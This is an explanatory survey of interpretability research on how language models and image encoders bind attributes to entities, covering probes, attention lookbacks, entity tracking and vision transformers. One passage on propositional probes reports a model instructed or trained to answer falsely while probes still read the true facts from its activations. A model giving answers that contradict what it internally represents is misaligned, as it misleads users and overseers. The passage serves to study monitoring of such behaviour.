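If bound tokens have matching tags, a researcher should be able to read a passage's facts directly from the model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool for this and tests it on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gives a country, a job and a favourite food for each of two people.

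The method first uses ordinary probes to identify the names, countries, jobs and foods among the tokens. Each value has one direction, the average activation for that value minus the average over its category, and a token that matches no direction well enough counts as empty. For each attribute it finds, the method then picks the name whose tag matches best, which gives propositions such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

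Measuring how well two tags match is harder. Feng and colleagues assume a matrix H exists for which b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large only when k and k′ are equal. To find H, they took a passage that pairs two people with two countries, then moved both name tags to their midpoint and both country tags to theirs. This erased the binding, so the model could match people to countries only at chance. They then added a vector x to Alice's tag and subtracted it from Bob's, and added a vector y to France's tag and subtracted it from Thailand's.

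Let m be the midpoint of the names' tags, and suppose the model's preference depends on the match sᵀHt between a name's tag s and a country's tag t. For Alice, France now leads Thailand by 2(m + x)ᵀHy. For Bob, Thailand leads France by 2(x − m)ᵀHy. The terms with m cancel, so the correct country's average lead is 2xᵀHy. Changing only the names or only the countries gives the correct country no average lead, and binding returns only if x and y match under H. Feng and colleagues therefore measured the average probability of a correct answer and differentiated it once with respect to x and once with respect to y, which estimates H up to scale.

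Exchanging the activations of two names within 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough to exchange their countries. The exchange also worked in passages with three people, although the calculation had used only two. A standard alternative, which trains a subspace by gradient descent on two-person passages, failed to exchange the countries of the second and third people.

The complete method recovered all six facts in 97% of passages made of simple template sentences like those in its training data, 55% of short stories with the same facts, and 26% of Spanish translations of those stories. Asking the model directly succeeded in 100%, 93% and 40% of cases, respectively. Many of the method's errors came from its first stage, where the food probe found the right pair of foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts. The method scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 on the overlap between recovered and true facts,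 a measure that gives partial credit.

When a random 50-dimensional subspace replaced the binding subspace, the method never recovered all six facts from the template passages. The overlap was 0.33, the value that results when half of the attributes go to the wrong person, because the two lists then share three of their nine distinct propositions. The binding subspace therefore supplies the pairing, which the ordinary probes can't provide.

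The probes show that the model can represent much of who has what even when it answers incorrectly. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the template passages, asking the model recovered all six facts only 7% of the time, while the probes recovered them 98% of the time. After they trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, the overlap between its answers and the truth fell to zero, but the probes' overlap with the truth was 0.68.

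Bias can also affect the binding itself. When a passage described a female CEO and a male nurse, the probes made some stereotyped errors, though fewer than the model made in its answers. Dai and colleagues applied the grid from their 2026 paper to the same kind of passage and matched gender to occupation with 95% accuracy when the pairing fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. So at least some of the bias in the earlier probes may come from an imperfect estimate of the binding subspace.

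That estimate has other weaknesses. In passages with three people, the match scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, even though exchanging their activations worked. The subspace also partly reflects token order. But two expressions that refer to the same person had the same binding vector, which wouldn't happen if the vectors simply encoded a count of mentions.

### The attribute's own vector

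If the model simply adds the tags, f_A(France) is the same whoever lives there, so the ordinary probes in Feng and colleagues' tool need only one direction for each country.

The strongest evidence for this is Feng and Steinhardt's patching test, in which activations from one person's country worked for another person without any averaging. The exchange of tags is somewhat weaker evidence, because Δ_A is an average over many countries. One such vector worked for nearly every passage, which shows that any interaction between country and tag was too small to change the answers, though a small interaction could still exist.

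The same separation appears when one object has two colours. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used passages in which a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. A tag for the cup can't distinguish these colours, so the model must also mark the context in which each one holds. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, the researchers found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controlled which colour the model reported. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as fiction, also worked for others, such as beliefs and the past. Steele and colleagues describe the colour as being in a "value slot" that all these contexts share, with a separate signal that selects which context's colour to read.

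Models don't always represent the two members of a pair separately. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task that lists options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then shows a film review and asks for the letter that matches its sentiment. They used a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model because LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task. They copied activations from a prompt with the two letters exchanged. Copying only those for the last part of each option word ("ative" or "itive") and the space after it was enough to change nearly all the answers.

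Binding IDs should produce no effect here, because the option words were the same and in the same order in both prompts, which would make their activations interchangeable. The activations at "Negative" must have included the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. The experiment doesn't show whether the model adds a transformed copy of the letter to the vector for "Negative" or forms a separate vector for each combination.

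## How does a language model find the right attribute when asked?

Matching tags are useful only if a later step in the model can compare them, and attention can make this comparison. Each layer has many attention heads running in parallel. A head computes a query vector q for the token that is gathering information. For that token and every earlier one, it also computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The inner product q·k is the token's score, and the head converts the scores into weights:

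weight of token s = exp(q·kₛ / √d) / Σₜ exp(q·kₜ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the query at the end of a question about Alice contains her tag and the key at "France" contains a matching tag, most of the weight goes to "France", and the head copies the country to the end of the question.

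Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this pattern a lookback. The model copies reference information, such as a person's place in the order of mention, to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and it sits alongside the payload, which is the information to retrieve. The copy at the later token is the pointer. The pointer serves as a query and the address as a key, and when they match, attention brings the payload to the later token. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process a passage before they reach the question, and storing labelled information takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

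In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob pours beer, Carla then pours coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. On their account, Llama 3 70B needs two lookbacks to answer. The activations at "coffee" contain the order numbers of Carla and her container as addresses, and the drink's order number as the payload. The first lookback therefore fetches only "second drink", which the second lookback uses as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

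To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied the activations at the last token of this prompt into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. The activations at those layers must have contained a pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story.

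Changing the order numbers at the characters and containers had an effect only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. When they didn't, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. Similarly, Feng and Steinhardt restored the original answers by exchanging both sets of tags.

### Three ways to reach the same answer

With two characters, every fact comes either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 facts and found that order numbers work well mainly at the start and end of the list. In the middle, models also rely on two other signals.

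Their main test uses two prompts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then depends on what those activations contain.

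| Mechanism | What the copied activations contain | Answer in the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second fact" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The fact about Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | | Tea |

Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a model reads "Tim loves tea" and is then asked "Who loves tea?" A lexical search would look for a name whose activations link it to tea, but the activations at "Tim" can't contain that link because "tea" comes later. The activations at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", though. When the question mentions tea, the model attends to the first "tea", retrieves the pointer, and passes it to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

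Because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, the patch might have copied the answer itself and not a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second passage with "cod", a word that doesn't occur in the first. Gemma 2 2B did not answer "cod", as one would expect if the patch contained a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they patched one layer later, after the model had fetched its answer, it did answer "cod", so it can name a word that is missing from the passage.

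Blocking attention between particular tokens gave further evidence. For questions whose answer came first in its fact, the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions whose answer came second, they stopped that word from attending to any entity in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. These results make sense if the lexical signal comes from the word in the question itself, while the reflexive signal has to come from the passage.

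### How the three signals combine

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of them did all ten, which covered topics including musicians, laboratory experiments and Python variables. In lists of 20 facts, position almost completely determined the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last. When it pointed to the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from facts near the one that position indicated.

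In an ordinary prompt, all three signals point to the same fact. The patch makes them disagree, so the low figure is not an error rate. When position agreed with one of the other signals, the model consistently chose the fact that both pointed to.

In the middle of the list, the answer's place in its fact determines which of the other two signals dominates. The reflexive signal dominates if the answer is the first entity in the fact, and the lexical signal dominates if it is the last. Both contribute if the answer is in between.

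Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in fact i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here n is the number of facts, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example above). N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional term also raises the scores of neighbouring facts. The curve's width σ varies with the place in the list. Each 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single fact. The weights w and the numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to data.

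The data came from Gemma 2 2B on lists of 20 musicians. For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the researchers averaged the model's answer probabilities over 150 patched prompts. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched averages held out from fitting. The similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1 and distributions with no overlap score 0.

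| Version of the formula | Answer comes first in its fact | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
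| Equal probability for every fact | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, while exact position alone averages 0.44, which is worse than giving every fact the same probability. Much of the gap between the two averages comes from treating position as exact. Position modeled as a bell curve averages 0.76 on its own, more than either of the other signals. So position matters a great deal, but in the middle of the list it indicates a region more than a single fact.

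Because the data are averages, the formula can't show why the curve is wide. The model might have a blurred signal in every prompt, or a sharp signal that is off by a different amount in each one. Either would make the model confuse neighbouring facts when the other signals are weak.

The pattern also differs a little from the one Zhou found in lists of at most eight facts. Zhou found that neighbouring places were closer together later in the list, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the last place was easy to tell apart again.

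### Facts spread through a longer text

Lists of facts are unusual in real text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the facts, up to 500 tokens at a time. The mixture of signals in Gemma 2 2B hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, although positional information also became less precise. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first fact, and was stronger in the second half.

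This might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts, which researchers call "lost in the middle". As the lexical signal fades, the model has to depend on a positional signal that no longer identifies a single fact. But the experiment doesn't show that this causes the errors people see in ordinary use. It tested one small model on one task, and the weakest region was most of the first half, not only the middle.

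### What attention compares

The patching tests show what the last token's activations contain, but not which parts of a query and key produce a match. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find them. To study order, for example, they collect many queries q, each with a key k₊ from the box whose place in the list matches the question and keys k₋ from other boxes. They then compute

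ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ

Each entry of q kᵀ is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. The subtraction cancels anything that affects both kinds of key equally, so the remainder comes from the match in order. The singular value decomposition of ΔC gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and shows how many pairs matter.

Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small attention heads trained on data with a known structure. The method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all its features. When the head had too few, it represented the features in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

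They then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using passages with nine objects in nine boxes and questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" In the Llama heads that performed this task, the order signal usually took up two or three dimensions and the lexical signal nine or ten. Queries and keys for the same position in the order lined up in the order subspace, and those for the same object lined up in the lexical subspace.

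To test whether the heads used these directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. These results support two of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms with a different method. The experiment doesn't test the reflexive mechanism, which matters most when the answer comes first in its fact.

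The same directions can divide up a head's score. Splitting the query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder gives

q·k = q_order·k + q_lexical·k + q_rest·k

In one example, the head gave the correct box the most attention overall, but the order part of its score also favoured one wrong box, and the lexical part favoured another. Neither mistake would have been visible in the final weights. Part of the score also remained in the last term, so these heads compare more than order and object identity.

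### When one token describes two entities

Lookbacks depend on the model storing each fact at its own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single token can hold facts about two entities and, if so, whether the model can use both. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each written to suggest one of 15 traits, and trained probes to predict the traits from the activations at the ends of sentences. The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's quite well.

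The two traits were in separate "slots". The probe directions for a trait of the current character were nearly unrelated to the directions for the same trait of the previous character, with a correlation of 0.11. So "patient" has at least two directions in this model, and a probe trained on one slot would largely miss the trait in the other.

This resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted, but the second slot isn't a rotated copy of the first. A rotation would preserve how similar the traits are to one another, but these similarities correlated at only 0.34 between the slots. Some other matrix might still map one slot to the other, and noise in the weaker probes could have lowered the correlation.

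The model used the slots for different purposes. The previous-entity slot helped it identify who came after Alice, or detect that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. But for questions such as "What is the tall entity's name?", it used only the current-entity slot, even though the probes could also read the answer from the previous-entity slot.

This may explain a failure on sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where the token "food" has to belong to two facts. When a second sentence reversed the roles and mentioned drinks, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other large models had trouble identifying who prepared what. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these newer models may have developed a better binding method, though the probing results above come from Qwen3-32B.

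### When the facts change

In all these tasks, a fact stays true once the passage has stated it. But if a passage says that someone moves the jam to another box, a model could update its record of the boxes as it reads, or keep the original facts and work out the result when asked.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that models mostly do the latter. Their passages describe seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained probes on CodeLlama 13B's activations at the last token. Probes predicting whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes predicting which box each object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. So the activations at the last token encoded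 the contents of the box in question but not a record of all seven.

The model seemed to collect the sentences relevant to that box in parallel at the end, rather than work through the changes one at a time, layer by layer. If it had worked through them in order, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence.

The model handles an object being put in a box much like a statement that the object was there from the start. The two cases relied on partly different attention heads, but those heads passed on the object's place in the order through the same subspace. When an object is removed, the model instead marks it as removed at the object's token, which makes the model less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. Erasing this mark brought the object back into the answer. A probe could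 also find a mark at the box's token that specified which object had left which box, but erasing that mark made no difference.

Tang and colleagues predicted from this that the models would fail in three situations missing from the original test.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The passage removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
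| Two boxes each have a pill, and the passage removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The passage removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark fixed 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to identify which event came last.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied passages that swap the contents of boxes. For example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, and the passage then swaps the contents of R and S. On their account, the objects keep their original binding IDs, and the model changes the ID it searches for. When asked about Box R, the model would start with ID 0, change it to 1 because of the swap, and fetch the object with ID 1, the sock, from its original sentence. If the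 model instead updated everything at once, it would already link Box R to the sock after the swap.

Their patching results in Gemma 2 9B fit this account. Information about the sock reached the answer from the place where the passage first mentioned the sock, while information about the boxes came through the swap sentence. The researchers also copied activations from the full stop after a different swap. If the update were complete, this should have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only one. Copying the activations at the end of the question had a stronger effect and worked for every box.

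The model can usually find the right attribute with only a small fraction of its attention heads. When Oh and Demberg kept 38 of its 672 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, accuracy fell only from 100% to 89%. With random sets of 38 heads, accuracy was 34%, about chance level for three objects.

They also tested whether the heads that select the object compare binding IDs. Shifting the heads' queries from one ID towards another changed which ID received the most attention in 47% of cases, against 6% for a random shift. Shifting the keys changed it in 31%, and shifting both, which should make them match again, changed it in only 12%. The effects were much weaker in Gemma 3 12B, and in two Llama models the shifts to queries and keys did not cancel out, so the evidence for direct matching comes mainly from one of the four models.

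The two studies of changing facts agree that models compute most of the answer when the question arrives, but differ on how much they compute beforehand. Tang and colleagues could not read a box's updated contents from the model's representation of the sentence that changed them, whereas Oh and Demberg found information in the representation of the swap sentence that already affected the answer for one box. Both findings can hold if this representation includes the fact that R and S traded contents but not what each now contains.

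Oh and Demberg's passages had only one swap that mattered, so a sequence of overlapping swaps would be a harder test. If R and S trade contents and then S and T do, Box R ends up with the sock, but if S and T trade first, it ends up with the toy. A model that collects both swaps in parallel without tracking their order couldn't distinguish these cases.

### Old values that compete with the current one

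If a model keeps old facts alongside new ones and selects between them at the end, it may use an old one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this error stale binding. Unlike misbinding, stale binding gives the right entity an attribute that the entity used to have. They repeatedly changed the value of one variable and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the latest value. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. The model made almost no errors on prompts of the same length in which the value never changed.

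The model still held the current value. In a related test with conversations about changing preferences, when the model answered with an old value, a probe at that point assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. But attention had shifted towards the old values. When Guo and colleagues replaced the keys at the old values with keys from a matching prompt that the model answered correctly, they recovered about half of the difference in scores between the right and wrong answers. Replacing the key at the current value made the result worse. The main problem was therefore competition from the old values rather than a weak signal from the current one.

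The attention formula shows how such competition grows with the number of old values. Suppose the current value's score, after division by √d, is 2 higher than every old value's. With one old value, the current one gets 88% of the weight. With eight it gets 48%, and with 64 only 10%, even though it still has the highest score.

Other behavioural tests found the same kind of error. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one when there were fewer updates, and came from further back as the number of updates grew. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier values interfered with later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models it compared. Human memory for word pairs usually shows the opposite pattern.

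More capable models tolerate more updates. GPT-5 correctly answered all 36 of Guo and colleagues' prompts with 256 old values, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them, even after writing out some reasoning. But on 40 questions about logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 9 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 18, with nine more of its responses reaching the length limit. Both models answered every question correctly when given the final situation directly. These failures may not come from attention to old values, because each answer depends on a long chain of earlier moves, and a single mistake in the chain can make the answer wrong.

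## Do image encoders record which features belong together?

The usual image encoder, a vision transformer (ViT), cuts an image into a grid of patches and processes them with the same attention operation as a language model. In text, "red" and "square" start out at separate tokens, but a single image patch may show a whole red square, a corner of it, or parts of two objects. The ViT ends with a spatial token for each patch and usually a summary token for the whole image. Either could contain information about which colour goes with which shape, but experiments on crowded scenes find far more of it in the spatial tokens.

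### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues measure binding with their feature code F, which lists the properties in a scene, and their object code O, which lists the combinations. If Z is a network's representation of the scene, its binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code before anyone looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. In the coin-toss example with the red square and the blue circle, H(O) is 1 bit. If the best possible decoder can use Z to pick the right scene 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so Z contains 0.53 bits of binding information.

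Some of this information may concern only the features. For example, a representation that records the absence of green rules out every green object without pairing anything. A stricter measure subtracts the feature information:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction is valid because the object code determines the feature code. If you know which objects are present, you also know which colours and shapes are present, so any information Z carries about F is also information about O.

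Computing H(O | Z) exactly would require the true probability of every object code given Z, which is out of reach for a real network. Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe that assigns probabilities to the possible object codes. The probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct code, and they prove that

loss = H(O | Z) + D

Here D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss therefore can't be lower than H(O | Z), so H(O) minus the loss can understate the binding information but not overstate it. Suppose a probe in the coin-toss case is right 90% of the time but assigns the scene it predicts a probability of only 70%. Its loss is 0.64 bits, and the estimate drops from 0.53 bits to 0.36.

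The stricter measure has no such guarantee. A weak feature probe understates I(F; Z), which makes the difference between the two terms too large.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a later layer can't contain more binding information than an earlier one, because the network computes each layer from the one before. The pixels already contain all of this information, so the interesting question is how simple a probe can be and still recover the pairing.

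### Eighteen objects in one vector

For their main experiment, Huang and colleagues generated pictures from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which combine into 64 possible objects. Each picture uses 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes, and shows 18 of their 36 combinations at random places without overlap. Every chosen colour and shape appears at least once. There are about 8 billion ways to pick the 18 objects, so specifying them takes 32.9 bits. The choice of colours and shapes adds 7.0 bits in the test set, which brings H(O) to 39.9 bits.

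The encoder was DINOv2-Large, which was trained on images without labels or captions. Each possible object had its own probe. Each probe also received the correct answers for objects earlier in the list, because the presence of one object changes the odds for the others. The training and test pictures shared no feature codes or object codes.

| Tokens | Probe | Loss (bits) | Binding information (bits) | Share of 39.9 bits | Beyond the features (bits) |
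|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.3 |
| Summary | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 12.5 |
| Summary | Deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 13.9 |
| Spatial | Attention, then quadratic | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 31.0 |

A quadratic probe can use products of pairs of numbers in the vector as well as the numbers themselves. The deep probe has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one but recovered only slightly more. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the binding information in the summary token is quadratic, and that the token contains less than half of the total. However, 48.5% is a lower bound, because a better probe might find more.

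### Why a linear probe misses the pairing

If each of the 64 objects always added the same vector to the summary token, and no object's vector were a weighted sum of the others', a linear probe could recover the objects exactly. So an object's contribution must vary from picture to picture, perhaps with its position or its neighbours.

That makes a linear probe fail in this small case. Suppose the vector has four numbers, which stand for red on the left, red on the right, square on the left and square on the right.

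| Left | Right | Vector | Red square present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes |
| Blue circle | Red square | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Yes |
| Red circle | Blue square | (1, 0, 0, 1) | No |
| Blue square | Red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | No |

The two "yes" vectors add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the two "no" vectors. A linear probe's scores for the "yes" scenes therefore have the same total as its scores for the "no" scenes, so no threshold can separate them. A quadratic probe can multiply red on the left by square on the left, do the same for the right, and add the results. This gives 1 for both "yes" scenes and 0 for both "no" scenes.

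Huang and colleagues tested for a structure of this kind by making the quadratic probes share their weights. The score for a red square became

(U_red x) · (V_square x) + b

where x is the probe's input. The matrix U_red appears in the probe for every red object, and V_square in the probe for every square. In the small case, U_red would pick out the first two numbers and V_square the last two. With one-sixth of the parameters, the loss rose by only 2.4 bits, from 22.0 to 24.4. Most of what the quadratic probes recover is therefore available through a single projection for red that works with every shape. The experiment doesn't show what plays the part of "left" and "right" in DINOv2. It also doesn't show that the shared weights would work for a new combination, because all 64 objects occurred in training.

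The figure of 0.3 bits for linear probes depends on subtracting the 5.4 bits of feature information that a quadratic probe found. Subtracting the 2.6 bits that a linear feature probe found would instead leave 3.1 bits, still less than a tenth of the 32.9 available. Linear probes also look better by accuracy. They made 37% fewer errors than always answering "absent", whereas someone who knew every colour and shape but none of the pairings, and took into account that there were 18 objects, would make about 18% fewer. So the summary token does contain some pairing information in linear form.

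Linear probes do very well when scenes contain fewer objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), linear probes on the single image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2 correctly identified both objects in two-object scenes about 92% to 99% of the time. The vector for a scene was close to the sum of one vector per object, and this sum accounted for 75% to 88% of the variation between scenes.

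Uselis and colleagues also took CLIP's image vectors and subtracted the average vector for each colour and kind of object in the scene. The accuracy of new probes then fell from 94% to 5% for the separate properties, but only from 96% to 85% for the objects. The subtraction leaves mostly the interaction terms, which preserve the binding.

Two-object scenes are an easy test, however. Linear probes identified the objects 71% of the time even with an untrained encoder. The two studies also used different images and scoring rules, so the number of objects may not explain the whole difference in their results.

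They also seem to disagree about how consistently encoders combine colour and shape across objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict an image's vector from a list of its colours and shapes. When they tested these networks on objects missing from the training data, probes on the predicted vectors identified the objects less than 20% of the time. This suggests that the encoders combine colour and shape somewhat differently for each object. Training the shared-weight probe without red squares and then testing it on red squares would directly compare the two results.

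### Why the spatial tokens do better

The probe for spatial tokens works like an attention head that learns one query for each object, such as the red square. It uses the attention weights to average the tokens, and a quadratic probe takes that average as input. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on a patch that showed it.

The lack of overlap between objects helps explain the 92.2% result. A patch on the red square can record "red" and "square" without interference from other objects, much like a slot, so the probe only has to find the right patch.

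The spatial tokens also contain many more numbers than the summary token, so we should expect them to have some advantage. But they have little advantage for features, where the best probe had a loss of 1.2 bits on the spatial tokens and 1.3 bits on the summary token. The summary token therefore records which colours and shapes are present nearly as well as the spatial tokens do, and mainly loses their pairing. This matters in practice because CLIP compares an image with a caption using one vector for each, while VLMs usually receive the spatial tokens.

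### Crowding, occlusion and photographs

For harder images, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the spatial tokens and measured the share of binding information beyond the features. Averaging discards most of the spatial layout, so we can conclude little from these results about the full set of tokens.

CLIP's share fell as the number of colours and shapes rose from one to seven each, but it fell much more slowly than the exponential growth in possible pairings.

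Occlusion also reduced the share. In computer-generated scenes of solid objects, lowering the camera makes the objects in front hide more of those behind. As the camera moved from its highest position to its lowest, DINOv2's share fell steadily from 58.7% to 45.0%.

The photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people labelled objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues paired the 20 most common object types with either 20 colours or the 20 most common attributes.

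| Encoder | Coloured shapes (7 × 7) | Rendered solids | Photographs, colours | Photographs, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The probes resolved similar shares of the uncertainty for photographs and for the coloured shapes, and higher resolution helped CLIP on every dataset. The figures for photographs are less certain because nobody controls which objects appear together in them. Huang and colleagues assumed that objects occur independently, which may overstate the initial uncertainty and therefore the share that the probes resolved.

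Huang, Li and colleagues proposed a geometric score for binding in an earlier workshop paper, *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*. The score is based on the angles between the subspaces for different concepts. They also designed pairs of images with the same features combined differently, so that a model can't succeed by recognising the features alone.

### Which patches belong to the same object?

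An encoder could also record that two patches show parts of one object, which is a different kind of binding. The encoder could group the patches correctly without recording that the object is a red square, or record "red square" at one patch without marking which other patches the square covers. The two kinds of binding are related because a large object's colour may be visible at any of its patches, while its shape depends on edges far apart.

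Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patches from photographs to predict whether both belonged to the same object. With DINOv2-Large, the best probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 77.2% for a threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors and 72.6% for always answering "different". The best probe was again quadratic, meaning that it multiplied numbers from one patch by numbers from the other. A linear probe did much worse because it only adds a score for one patch to a score for the other, so its output can't depend on whether the two patches match.

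The signal depends on how the encoder was trained. An encoder trained to classify images reached 84.2% and CLIP reached 82.9%, but a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches, reached 76.3%.

The probe may have relied on the kind of object, since patches from a dog and a chair are easy to separate. Li and colleagues therefore made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe separated even the identical cars, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. Only the position information that the encoder adds at the start can distinguish two identical patches, and this information became harder to read near the end of the network. An encoder's last layer may therefore be the wrong place to look for the difference between two similar objects.

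Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the overall accuracy hides a strong effect of distance. In a newer model, DINOv3, the probe gave two patches of the same large object an average probability of 0.74 of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, but only 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The probability fell roughly as

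P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance and c is the level at which the curve flattens out. This level seems to reflect the kind of object more than the individual one. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even at matched distances. As one would expect from the effect of distance, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. A high score for grouping patches can thus come largely from neighbouring patches, with the object's class helping over longer distances.

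Singal found no effect of occlusion after matching objects by size, whereas Huang and colleagues found a clear one. Both results can be right, because the visible patches of a half-hidden cube may still group together even when too little of it shows to identify its shape.

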